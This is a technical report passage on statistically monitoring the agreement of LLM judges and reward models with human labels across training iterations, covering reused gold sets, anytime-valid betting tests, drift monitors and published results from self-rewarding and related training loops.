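Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how many labels a test set needs if it is reused for each new version of a model. To estimate accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability, their system needs about 46,000 labels for one model and 63,000 for 32 models if the developers don't see the results. If they see a pass or fail after each of the 32 tests, it needs about 157,000, because there are $2^{32}$ possible sequences of results and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. These numbers are large because the target is strict and the method assumes the worst case, but hiding the results reduces the labels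 needed for 32 models by more than half. When the set has been used for its planned number of tests, the system requests a new one and releases the old one to the developers. A team that has changed its judge in response to several alarms could retire its gold set in the same way.

### Betting on new cases

Another family of methods lets a team check the data after every observation and stop at any time. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid. Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026), in *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*, explain the most common construction as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis that observations between 0 and 1 have an average of $m$. After observation $X_n$, the gambler's wealth is

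$$W_n=W_{n-1}\bigl(1+\lambda_n(X_n-m)\bigr),$$

where the gambler chooses the stake $\lambda_n$ before seeing $X_n$. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, and by a theorem called Ville's inequality the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the test therefore raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

The flipped cases from the previous section suit this method well. Suppose the team sets aside a large pool of unlabelled outputs before training. In each round it runs $J_0$ and $J_t$ on unused outputs from the pool, and people label only those on which the verdicts differ. Let $X_n$ be 1 for a loss and 0 for a gain, so $m=1/2$ if agreement has not changed. With $\lambda_n=1$, each loss multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each gain halves it, so eight losses in a row would raise the alarm.

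A five-point drop at a flip rate of 10% means three in four flips are losses. The wealth then reaches 20 within 32 flipped cases about 80% of the time. A single one-sided test needs 23 flipped cases for the same power. The team must therefore plan for 40% more labels, but it can often stop early, and with a limit of 32 flipped cases it will use about 20 flipped cases on average. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) reports the same pattern for a different statistical problem, where the team must plan for a larger sample but does not use a larger one on average.

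The method looks better in this example than it usually would, because $\lambda_n=1$ happens to be the best stake for a three-to-one split. A team that has to learn the stake from the data will do worse. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, give an example with at most 100 observations in which an ordinary test has 91% power. A standard sequential test has 79% if the effect size is known in advance, and only 47% if it has to be estimated from the data. Holmes and Walker (2026) write in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* that existing methods often need nearly twice the sample to match an ordinary test.

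Both papers show that most of this disadvantage disappears if the maximum number of observations is known. Their methods track the probability that the planned final test will reject the hypothesis, given the data so far and assuming that the hypothesis is true. Koning and van Meer prove that this running probability can serve as an anytime-valid test that agrees with the ordinary test at the end, so it loses no power. To allow a definite rejection before the end, Holmes and Walker reject once the probability passes a threshold, which requires a maximum sample about 2% larger. Training runs usually have a planned length and a labelling budget, so these versions are a better choice than a test designed to run forever.

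Betting on new cases, rather than a fixed set, also lets the team change the judge after any result without invalidating the test, because the next round's cases are new to the current judge. But evidence of a drop accumulates only as the judge's losses accumulate. If the judge improves for ten rounds before it gets worse, the early improvements shrink the wealth and delay the alarm.

### Which iteration to compare with

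Comparing each iteration with the previous one shows what the latest update did, but it is a poor way to detect slow decline. Suppose the judge loses one point of agreement in every round, with 4% of verdicts flipping each time, and a team tests 600 cases with the correction for twenty iterations. Each comparison with the previous iteration has a 3.6% chance of detecting the loss, and the chance that at least one of the first ten detects it is about 31%. Comparing iteration 10 with iteration 0 has an 80% chance of detecting the accumulated ten-point loss, even if no flipped verdict ever flips back.

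Comparing neighbouring iterations also loses the benefit of overlapping tests. If each update flips a new random set of verdicts, the tests are nearly independent and the uncorrected false-alarm rate returns to about 64%. The comparison is more useful after an alarm, when developers can check the logged verdicts to see whether the losses came in one round or gradually.

Regulators face a similar choice when a company keeps updating medical software. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) considers a rule under which a new version must be shown to be at most five points worse than a reference version on sensitivity and specificity, and better on at least one of them. In one simulation, each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse.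 When the reference was the last approved version, the software consistently got worse on both measures, a decline that the drug-testing literature calls "bio-creep".

Their results also show a weakness of always comparing with the first version. In another simulation, the software improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The policy that always compared with the first version performed worst, because it approved any version that was still acceptable by the original standard. Similarly, a judge whose agreement rises from 82% to 88% and falls back to 82% will pass every comparison with iteration 0.

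A team whose judge is supposed to improve therefore needs a second reference. It is safer to name one in advance, such as the judge at iteration 10, than to use the highest-scoring version so far, because choosing a judge by its score on the gold set inflates that score. If ten equally accurate versions vary independently and any two differ on 10% of verdicts, the best score on a set of 600 will be about 1.4 points above the average. The team should also count the comparisons with the second reference when dividing the error rate.

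### A monitor for the judge-human gap

Li's method for telling a worse product from a changed judge uses bets of this kind. It is meant for companies that monitor a deployed product with an AI judge. Li's gold set comes from public data with human ratings. HelpSteer2 has assistant responses rated on five criteria, and TL;DR has summaries rated on four. The method works as follows:

1. Freeze the cases and their human labels, with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
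2. At regular positions in the stream of product outputs, such as every fifth, draw one gold case at random and have the current judge score it. The same case can come up again.
3. For each criterion, convert the judge's score $y$ and the human label $h$ into a rescaled gap, $g=(y-h+1)/2$. A value of 0.5 means that they match, and lower values mean that the judge was harsher than the human.
4. Compare $g$ with its baseline $q_0$, the average gap of the original judge over the whole gold set. A judge that was always slightly lenient will therefore not cause an alarm by staying that way.
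5. Place two bets on each criterion. One multiplies its wealth by $1+\lambda(q_0-g)$ and grows if the judge becomes harsher. The other uses $1+\lambda(g-q_0)$ and grows if it becomes more lenient. The stake depends only on earlier gaps.
6. Raise the alarm when any of these wealths reaches $2R/\alpha$, where $R$ is the number of criteria. Li sets $\alpha$ to 10%, so the threshold is 100 for HelpSteer2 and 80 for TL;DR.

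For example, if the baseline is 0.5 and the judge scores a case 0.25 below its label, then $g=0.375$. With a stake of 1, the bet on harshness grows by a factor of 1.125. Forty such results in a row would take it past 100.

A separate set of bets tests for a fall in the product's scores. Li's rule combines the two alarms using a guard window of $W$ positions. It attributes the problem to the judge if the gold-set alarm sounds alone, before the product alarm, or no more than $W$ positions after it. It does so even if the product has also got worse, because a changed judge makes the product alarm unreliable. It attributes the problem to the product if the product alarm sounds and the gold-set alarm has not sounded by the end of the window.

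### What the monitor detected

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 positions, with a change at position 300 and 60 runs per condition. In one condition the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient overall. The runs drew on stored scores for about 1,500 items per dataset, so the 60 runs in this condition are random orderings of a single version change.

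Li compared the betting method with a z-test on a rolling window of recent gaps, repeated at the 5% level after every new score. In streams with no change, the z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR, compared with 3% on each dataset for the betting method.

Whether the betting method detected the version change depended heavily on how often the judge re-scored gold cases.

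| Gold set and schedule | Re-scorings after the change | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases, every 20th position | 45 | 7% | 7% |
| 150 cases, every 8th position | 112 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 cases, every 5th position | 180 | 100% | 83% |

The set and the schedule changed together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The schedule probably explains most of the difference, because each re-scoring is one bet regardless of the set's size. Even with the best schedule, the median alarm on HelpSteer2 came 498 positions after the change, or about 100 re-scorings. The 100% is also slightly high. Li gives 97% elsewhere for the same setting, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change.

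The version change was an easy test of the rule for attributing a drop to the judge or the product, because a more lenient judge cannot trigger an alarm that responds only to falling scores. A stricter prompt was a harder test. With 200 cases, every fifth position and a guard window of 50, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs and 5 of 120 TL;DR runs. A window of 300 reduced these errors to 10 and 0 runs. With the wider window, the rule takes longer to attribute a drop to the product, but it does not attribute drops to an unchanged judge more often.

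### Changes that cancel out

Li's method tracks the average gap, so it misses changes in opposite directions that cancel out. On HelpSteer2's correctness criterion, the average score moved by only −0.008 with the new Gemini version, although Li describes that version as uniformly more lenient. The two versions gave different scores on 30.0% of items. A monitor that tracked correctness alone would almost certainly have missed the change. Li's monitor detected the new version through larger shifts on other criteria, such as 0.064 for helpfulness and 0.072 for verbosity.

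Such changes can matter more for training than a uniform shift, which methods like GRPO cancel. A team could keep Li's bets but replace the gap with 1 if the judge matches the human label and 0 if it does not, with $A_0$ as the baseline. A score that becomes too high on one case and one that becomes too low on another would then both count as losses. Losses and gains in agreement can still cancel, so the team should also log the flip rate.

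This replacement also solves a problem with judges that train alongside the agent. Li's alarm responds to any change from the original gap, even one that brings the judge closer to the human labels, so it will sound if training corrects a judge that started out too lenient. Using matches instead of gaps lets the team bet only on a fall in agreement.

Changes in different kinds of case can also hide each other. Li's product monitor uses separate bets for each topic because a version that pooled the topics missed a mild decline in one of them in every run. The gold-set monitor pools its topics to save labels, so it will probably be slow to detect a change in the judge that affects only one kind of task.

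### Re-scoring the same cases adds no labels

Li's alarm tests whether the judge's average gap on the 50 or 200 cases in the gold set is the same as before, so its guarantee applies only to those cases. Scoring a case again gives more information about how the judge behaves on that case, but none about cases outside the set.

Suppose a new version of the judge is exactly as accurate in the population as the old one, but gives different verdicts on 10% of cases. On a set of 200, its agreement with the human labels will typically differ from the old version's by about 2.2 points, purely because of which cases are in the set. If the difference is a drop, bets on repeated draws from the set will eventually detect it. With a good stake and a threshold of 20, that takes roughly 1,800 draws, or nine times the size of the set. The test would then raise an alarm over a drop that is real on the 200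 cases but absent in the population.

Drawing one case at a time makes sense in a deployed product, because nobody knows when the judge will change and each call to it costs money. In a training loop, the team knows when each update happens and can score the whole set straight afterwards. If the judge always repeats its verdicts, one pass gives the exact agreement on those cases, and betting on further draws adds no information. If the verdicts vary between runs, a few more passes are enough. The remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of human labels, which the corrected tests on a fixed set take into account but repeated draws do not. Betting can gather evidence about the population from one round to the next only if it uses new cases, as in the example with flipped verdicts.

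Li's way of assigning blame carries over more easily, but in training the team usually has to explain a rise in average reward rather than a drop, and wants to know whether the agent has improved or the judge has become more lenient. If the judge's scores on the gold set go up, the judge has changed, but this doesn't show how much of the rise in reward came from the judge, because the agent may have changed in the same round. To measure the judge's contribution, the team can have $J_0$ and $J_t$ score the same batch of the current agent's outputs. The difference between their average scores is the judge's contribution on that batch, and no human labels are needed.

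## What training runs found when they re-scored the judge

Several groups have published their judge's agreement with a fixed labelled set after every iteration, unlike *VeriFine*, whose set grows each round. The oldest results are from 2024 and cover Llama models that are now several generations old, so the levels of agreement are mainly of historical interest. How much agreement changed between iterations is still informative, because a team that re-scores a few hundred cases today faces the same noise.

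### Self-rewarding training

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B in rounds and tested each version as a judge on held-out replies from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked replies. The test set has 541 examples with an average of 2.85 ranked replies per prompt, or about 190 prompts in total. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them itself. The next version trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely and the rejected one less likely.

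| Measure | Baseline | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Share of top-scored replies that people ranked best | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Share of prompts with the whole ranking right | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

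The largest gain in pairwise accuracy, 13.6 points, came before self-rewarding started. This is the difference between the baseline and iteration 1, two fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Iteration 1 was also trained on 1,630 examples of judging, which Yuan and colleagues had kept only if the scores agreed with the human ranking. Two rounds of self-rewarding then added 3.0 points. Over those two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its answers more than doubled in length.

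The figure in the second row of the table fell by 1.1 points in the last round, a difference of at most six replies. Its low overall level is more worrying than that drop. About 35% of replies are the best for their prompt, so a judge that gave top scores at random would reach about 35%. The trained judge reached only 43% to 44%, and the loop uses the answers it scores highest as training targets.

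The pairwise accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the third row. With 2.85 replies per prompt, random orderings would match the whole human ranking on at least about 22% of prompts, but the judge managed only 14.3%. A judge that orders 82% of pairs correctly should easily beat guessing. The judge probably tied many replies, and the pairwise accuracy probably leaves those ties out. If so, the pairwise accuracy covers only pairs that the judge scored differently, and it could rise because the judge started tying the difficult ones. The 26.6% that a different judge prompt scored on this set would then be mostly due to pairs in the wrong order rather than ties, which fits that prompt's Spearman correlation of −0.18.

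### Training the judge on its own judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) applied the loop to a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained it to judge as well as to answer. The model scores each answer 11 times, then acts as a "meta-judge" by comparing two of its judgments of the same answer and choosing the more accurate one. The best and worst judgments become a DPO pair.

The test set again comes from Open Assistant, with 190 prompts and 580 human-ranked replies. The judge scores each reply by averaging 11 judgments, and a tie counts as half right. The paper also includes a self-rewarding baseline with no judge training. Both runs used a rule that favours shorter answers when scores are close, because otherwise the answers grow longer each round.

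| Run and measure | Before the loop | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-rewarding, ties as half | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Meta-rewarding, ties left out | 64.6% | 62.0% | 68.3% | 65.2% | 64.8% |
| Self-rewarding baseline, ties as half | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Self-rewarding baseline, ties left out | 64.6% | 65.0% | 67.2% | 61.6% | 62.2% |

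Both runs started from a version of the model already trained on examples of judging. That training made almost no difference here, since the original model had scored 62.8% without it.

These figures are much lower than the 70B model's 78.7% to 81.7%, but the two papers probably treat ties differently, so their accuracies are not comparable. Spearman's rank correlations were similar, ranging from 0.21 to 0.38 for the meta-rewarding judge and from 0.28 to 0.35 for the 70B judge after its training on judging examples.

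### Which movements exceed the noise

With 190 cases, the sample-size formula gives a smallest detectable change of 6.4 points at a flip rate of 10% and 9.0 points at 20%. This treats each prompt as one case, as if all its pairs changed together. The 580 replies make at least 600 pairs, and if every pair were independent, the limits would fall to 3.6 and 5.1 points. For the 541 replies in the older set, they would be 3.9 and 5.5 points. The actual limits lie between these two cases, because a changed score for one reply can flip two of a prompt's three pairs but cannot affect the third.

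| Movement | Size in points | Above the limit with prompts as cases? | Above the limit with pairs as cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, baseline to iteration 1 | +13.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Yuan and colleagues, iteration 1 to 3 | +3.0 | No | No |
| Meta-rewarding, start to iteration 1 | −5.5 | No | Yes |
| Meta-rewarding, iteration 1 to 2 | +8.9 | Only at a 10% flip rate | Yes |
| Meta-rewarding, iteration 2 to 4 | −3.7 | No | Only at a 10% flip rate |
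| Meta-rewarding, start to iteration 4 | −0.2 | No | No |
| Self-rewarding baseline, iteration 2 to 3 | −3.9 | No | Only at a 10% flip rate |

These limits are for 80% power, and a somewhat smaller observed change can still be statistically significant. Yuan and colleagues' 3.0-point gain from self-rewarding would be significant if the pairs were independent and no more than 12% of them had changed. Neither paper reports how many pairs changed, although both teams had the verdicts needed to count them. The other measures in the first table also rose between iterations 1 and 3, but they come from the same verdicts on the same replies, so they add little independent evidence.

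The 8.9-point rise is the strongest evidence of a real change inside either loop. With prompts as cases and a flip rate of 20%, its p-value is about 0.006. However, the rise is the gap between the lowest and highest of five versions. Five versions allow ten pairwise comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction for these raises the p-value to 0.06. At a flip rate of 10%, the rise would still be clearly significant after the correction.

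Part of the rise only reverses the dip before it, and ties explain much of that dip. Counting ties as half makes agreement a weighted average of 50% for the tied pairs and the agreement on the rest, so the tie rate can be calculated from the two meta-rewarding rows if the paper pooled its pairs across prompts. By that calculation, the judge tied about 10% of pairs before the loop, 35% after iteration 1 and 9% after iteration 2. If the tie rate had stayed at 10%, agreement would have fallen by 2.4 points in the first round instead of 5.5. The judge at iteration 1 therefore tied far more pairs but was not much worse at ordering the replies it did separate.

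### Rising scores behind flat agreement

The judge's agreement with people was almost the same at the end of the meta-rewarding run as at the start, but its scores rose. When successive judges scored the same set of answers from the original model, the mean went from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. Since the answers were the same, the increase came entirely from the judge.

The cause was probably the meta-judge. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the higher score 63% of the time in the first iteration and 98% in the second, so almost every training pair in the second iteration taught the judge to score higher. The meta-judge also became more likely to choose whichever judgment came first, from 44% of comparisons to 68%, and 88% when both judgments gave the same score. This happened even though the method showed it each pair in both orders and gave less weight to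 wins in the favoured position to prevent such bias. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of such methods, still describes bias in meta-judging as an open question.

Rising scores harm the training when they crowd towards 5, because good and very good answers then get the same score. The paper reports that this made further improvement difficult to detect, and the high tie rate after iteration 1 fits this account. An equal rise in every score would leave rank agreement unchanged and do no harm. The recovery in iteration 2 may have come about because the judge had begun to give scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions asked for whole points, and so could again separate answers near the top of the scale.

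### Explaining the later decline

The judge's agreement with the human labels fell from 66.6% at iteration 2 to 63.0% at iteration 4. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes the drop to a distribution shift, in which the model's own answers had become different from the human replies in the test set. The test replies never changed, so the shift could only have lowered agreement by changing the judge's weights. A judge that adapts to machine-written answers may get worse at comparing human ones.

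The training schedule complicates this explanation. Only the first two iterations trained the model's judging. The third and fourth trained the model only on pairs of answers, partly because the meta-judge's position bias had become a problem. Agreement therefore fell after judge training had stopped, perhaps as a side effect of training the agent, which shared the judge's weights. The self-rewarding baseline never trained its judging, and its agreement fell by 3.9 points at the same iteration.

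The paper's best evidence for a distribution shift is that the judge showed no sign of decline on machine-written answers. These answers came from the original model, and GPT-4 served as the reference. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled consistently in both orders, the judge agreed with GPT-4 51.5% of the time before the loop, then 56.5%, 55.1%, 58.6% and 57.4%. In a second test, each judge picked its own best and worst of seven answers and GPT-4 checked the choice. Agreement rose from 60.1% at iteration 1 to 64.5% at iteration 4.

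This evidence is weak for three reasons. With 170 pairs, the smallest detectable change is 6.7 points at a flip rate of 10%. In the second test, each judge chooses its own pairs, so the cases differ between iterations. Finally, GPT-4 is not a human labeller and may share preferences with the trained judge.

A simpler explanation is that iteration 2's high figure was partly due to chance, as the highest of five noisy figures usually is. The final figure, 63.0%, is also very close to the initial 63.2%. The decline may be real, but 190 prompts are too few to rule out chance.

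The agent could apparently improve without better agreement. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for the advantage of long answers, rose from 25.5% before the loop to 39.4% after iteration 4. The baseline reached 35.5%. Another AI judge determined these win rates, so they don't show how much of the improvement people would have noticed.

### Human judgments and constructed labels

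Agreement can rise much more on benchmarks whose labels come from how the answers were made than on human-labelled ones. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained a judge with no agent in the loop and tested it on both kinds of label. They started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and built pairs of answers without using human preferences. In each pair, one answer responds to the user's instruction, and the other is a good answer to a slightly different instruction, which makes it a poor answer to the original. The current judge evaluated each pair up to 15 times, and one of its correct judgments became a training example for the next version.

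| Benchmark | Labels | Start | Iter. 1 | Iter. 2 | Iter. 3 | Iter. 4 | Iter. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly constructed | 75.4 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| MT-Bench, without ties | Human | 77.8 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 77.5 | 78.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Human | 65.5 | 68.4 | 69.5 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 71.0 |

The judge gained 12.9 points on RewardBench, compared with 5.5 on HelpSteer2 and 1.1 on MT-Bench. Most RewardBench labels are set by how the pair was built, such as a correct program next to one with a bug. The largest gain within RewardBench was in "Chat Hard", from 58.9 to 84.2. Part of that category is built the same way as the training data, where the wrong choice is a fluent answer to a similar but different instruction. The judge had learned to spot a particular kind of bad answer, which is useful but matters less often in ordinary human comparisons.

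The trained judge may also have had little room to improve on MT-Bench. GPT-4 scored 79.1, about the same as the trained judge, and annotator disagreement limits how high any judge can score. Still, a team that followed only RewardBench would have greatly overestimated how much the judge's agreement with humans had improved.

*J-Zero*, from August 2026, provides a more recent and longer record, covering ten iterations. Its judge is a reward model, which outputs a score without written reasoning. Chu and colleagues re-scored it on RM-Bench, another benchmark with constructed labels, and its average accuracy rose in every iteration, from 92.61% to 93.95%. Accuracy rose by 3.70 points on chat, 1.24 on mathematics, 0.34 on code and 0.10 on safety.

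The small average gain on RM-Bench came entirely from the hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Accuracy on these rose by 4.77 points, from 85.08% to 89.85%. On easy pairs, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, it fell by 0.74 points, from 97.40% to 96.66%. On normal pairs, where the styles match, it rose by only 0.01. This is what one would expect if the judge had come to rely less on style without getting better at recognising a correct answer. Chu and colleagues regard the loss on easy pairs as unimportant, since a strong agent rarely produces obviously bad answers. That is reasonable, because a judge that favours polish would reward the agent for polishing wrong answers.

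The judge improved even though its early training labels were poor. Half of the labels favour answers assembled from subtasks. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with only 21.1% of these in the first iteration, and with fewer than half until the fourth. The other half favour the agent's answers over those of the model that writes its tasks, and Claude agreed with 87.9% of these at first. Overall, Claude agreed with about 55% of the labels at the start. The judge trained for only eight steps per iteration, which may have limited the harm from poor labels.

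The small change in the judge's RM-Bench score came with a larger change in the agent's performance. The agent trained with a frozen judge kept pace with the one trained with an updated judge for three iterations, then levelled off. It finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended tasks, which other AI judges scored. Chu and colleagues did not measure the judge's agreement with people at any iteration.

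### Separating answers without knowing which is better

Other loops from 2026 focus on whether the judge can still tell the agent's answers apart. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), one model reads several answers by the current agent and writes yes-or-no criteria that distinguish them, and a frozen second model applies the criteria. The first model's training reward has two parts. One part is higher when the criteria split the answers more evenly, and the other is higher when the resulting scores match a stored ranking. (The paper calls the ranked examples anchors, but they are training data and so cannot also serve as a gold set.)

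The judge's average accuracy on six preference benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 58.1% after the first round of training. Ties apparently count as misses, because the untrained judge scored 36.4% on JudgeBench, a benchmark of pairs where guessing would score 50%. A judge could therefore gain many points by tying less often. An experiment that trained on each part of the reward separately supports this reading. The judge reached 56.9% when trained only to split the answers, with no information about which was better, and 52.7% when trained only on the rankings. JudgeBench's labels come from objectively correct answers and UltraFeedback's from GPT-4, so the six-benchmark average does not measure agreement with people.

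The paper then reports a second round, with the judge's accuracy plotted again. Training the judge on the updated agent's answers gave larger gains, while further training on the original agent's answers sometimes made the judge worse. The updated judge also produced a better agent than the old judge did.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) directly tracks whether rewards separate the agent's answers. The researchers first studied a run that alternates between training the agent and training the rubric writer on a fixed schedule. At five checkpoints, they measured the share of the same 100 prompts for which all of the agent's answers received the same reward, which gives GRPO no learning signal. The share was 32% at step 200, stayed between 27% and 29% up to step 800, and rose to 44% at step 1,000. Their own method, which switches to rubric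 training when rewards cluster near the top of the scale, kept the share between 22% and 25% late in training.

This measure needs no human labels, so a team can easily log it at every step. But it cannot replace agreement. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* points out that reversing every yes-or-no verdict would reverse the ranking of answers without changing the separation between them.

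## When the agent changes and the gold set does not

The judge in *VeriFine* scores how a driving model reasons about a road scene. Human experts scored 514 test cases from the model before training, mostly ordinary driving, and the first version of the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72. After a round of training, the researchers gathered 218 more test cases from the improved model, with harder scenes such as pedestrians or obstacles intruding into the car's lane. On these, the same judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.07 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.20), which is hardly distinguishable from no correlation. Re-scoring the first 514 cases with this judge would have given 0.72 again.

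The researchers then refined the judge on similar cases, and the second version reached a correlation of 0.74 on the 218 scenes, so a judge could score them much as the experts did. The figure of 0.07 does exaggerate the problem, because the researchers favoured cases where the judge and the experts disagreed or where the judge was close to its limits. The correlation over all of the improved model's outputs was probably higher.

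The judge's weakness also showed in training. The researchers trained the driving model with each version of the judge as the reward, each time from the same starting point and on randomly chosen scenes. A separate evaluator, which compares the model's reasoning with expert-checked references, scored the starting model 60.6 out of 100. Training with the first version of the judge lowered the score to 58.7, while the second raised it to 65.3 and the third to 68.5.

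### What a fixed set leaves out

The agreement rate $A(J,\pi)$ is the share of agent $\pi$'s outputs on which judge $J$ agrees with human labels. At iteration $t$, a gold set drawn before training estimates $A(J_t,\pi_0)$, but the quality of the reward depends on $A(J_t,\pi_t)$.

Suppose that 5% of the agent's early outputs make confident claims without evidence. The judge agrees with people on 30% of these outputs and on 85% of the rest, or 82% overall. If training raises the share of such outputs to 60%, agreement on the agent's new outputs falls to 52%, while agreement on the fixed gold set stays at 82%. Training may well cause such an increase if the judge wrongly passes these outputs.

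A team that has noticed the change can partly correct for it by reweighting the fixed set to match the current mix of outputs. A set of 200 would contain about ten unsupported claims, and giving them 60% of the weight would lower the estimate to about 52%. But with so much weight on ten cases, the estimate's standard error would be about nine points. Reweighting also cannot help with a kind of output that the original agent never produced.

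### Four judges on four batches

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) show that a judge can look stable on old cases but fail on new ones. They trained chat models for the AI characters on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their judge is a reward model trained on annotators' choices between two replies. Between September and December 2024, they trained four versions of the judge, each on all the data collected by then, and tested every version on every batch of data. The table shows pairwise accuracy on conversations that annotators read but did not take part in.

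| Reward model's latest training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A team that re-scored only the September batch would have seen accuracy between 71.5% and 74.2% throughout. But on the next batch, the first three versions scored only 57.2%, 55.7% and 61.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The results were worse on conversations that annotators held with the characters themselves. There the September model did no better than guessing, scoring between 50.0% and 51.3% on the three later batches.

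The December model scored at least 73.5% on each of the later batches, about as well as the September model did on its own batch, so the later batches were not simply harder. If the test pairs were kept out of training, the earlier models must have lacked something that could be learned from newer labels.

### Falling agreement without a worse judge

Agreement on fresh labels can also fall even if the judge is as good as before. As an agent improves, its outputs often become more alike in quality. People then disagree more often about which output is better, and this lowers the ceiling on the judge's agreement with them. The agent's success rate also rises, which alone can change raw agreement and kappa.

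Meta saw the first effect in 2023, when annotators compared pairs of replies in weekly batches to train Llama 2. As the model improved, the annotators rated a growing share of pairs as nearly equal. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched their choice on 80.7% of pairs where they rated one reply "significantly better", 67.5% where they rated it "better" and 60.9% where they rated it "slightly better". It matched only 54.7% of their choices where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure.

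A change in the mix of pairs can therefore lower the score by itself. For example, with invented shares of 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% for the four groups in an early batch, this reward model would score 67.9%. With shares of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30% in a later batch, it would score 63.7%. A team can check for this by asking annotators how strongly they prefer a reply and comparing agreement within each group across batches.

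Close pairs can also hide an improvement. Nie and colleagues had three people label each pair and tested a reward model before and after training on such labels. Its accuracy stayed at 59.0% when measured against one randomly chosen label per pair, but rose from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Adding more single-label cases would reduce the noise, but a small fresh batch may need several labels per case to show which cases are clear.

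### Scoring both judges on both sets

A team can separate a change in the judge from a change in the cases by using both the first judge and the current one to score the fixed set and a fresh sample of the current agent's outputs. This requires no labels beyond those on the fresh sample. The table shows an invented example with 300 cases in each set.

| | Fixed set | Fresh cases |
|---|---|---|
| First judge, $J_0$ | 82% | 70% |
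| Current judge, $J_t$ | 81% | 76% |

A team that knew only the first judge's score on the fixed set and the current judge's score on the fresh cases would see a fall from 82% to 76% and might restore the old judge. That would be a mistake, because the old judge agrees with people on only 70% of what the agent now produces. The updates lowered agreement by one point on the fixed set and raised it by six on the fresh cases.

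Comparing two judges on the same cases keeps the labels and the ceiling constant, so McNemar's test applies. If the judges give different verdicts on 15% of cases, the six-point gain is 2.7 standard errors from zero and the one-point loss is well within the noise. If the current judge had scored 62% on the fresh cases, the result on the fixed set would have looked just as good, even though the updates had lowered the judge's score by eight points on the outputs that now determine the reward.

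The first judge's fall from 82% to 70% is harder to interpret because the cases differ. Suppose two annotators agree on 85% of the old cases and 75% of the new ones. If label errors are equally likely on every case within a set, the label error rate has risen from about 8% to 15%. If $J_0$ were as accurate on the new cases as it was on the old ones, it would match 77% of the new labels. Noisier labels explain about five of the twelve points, and $J_0$'s lower accuracy explains the other seven. The current judge, which matches 76% of the new labels, is nearly as accurate on the new cases as $J_0$ was on the old ones.

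Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison with real judges in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They collected answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems from two groups of models. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems in a single attempt, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contains a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and the test questions are the same for both groups. The labels come from an answer key, so there is no annotator disagreement. A judge gets credit only if it picks the right answer in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25%. The results below are for judges built from Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model.

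| Judge | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without judge training | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| Trained on older models' answers | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Trained on newer models' answers | 58.8% | 60.9% |

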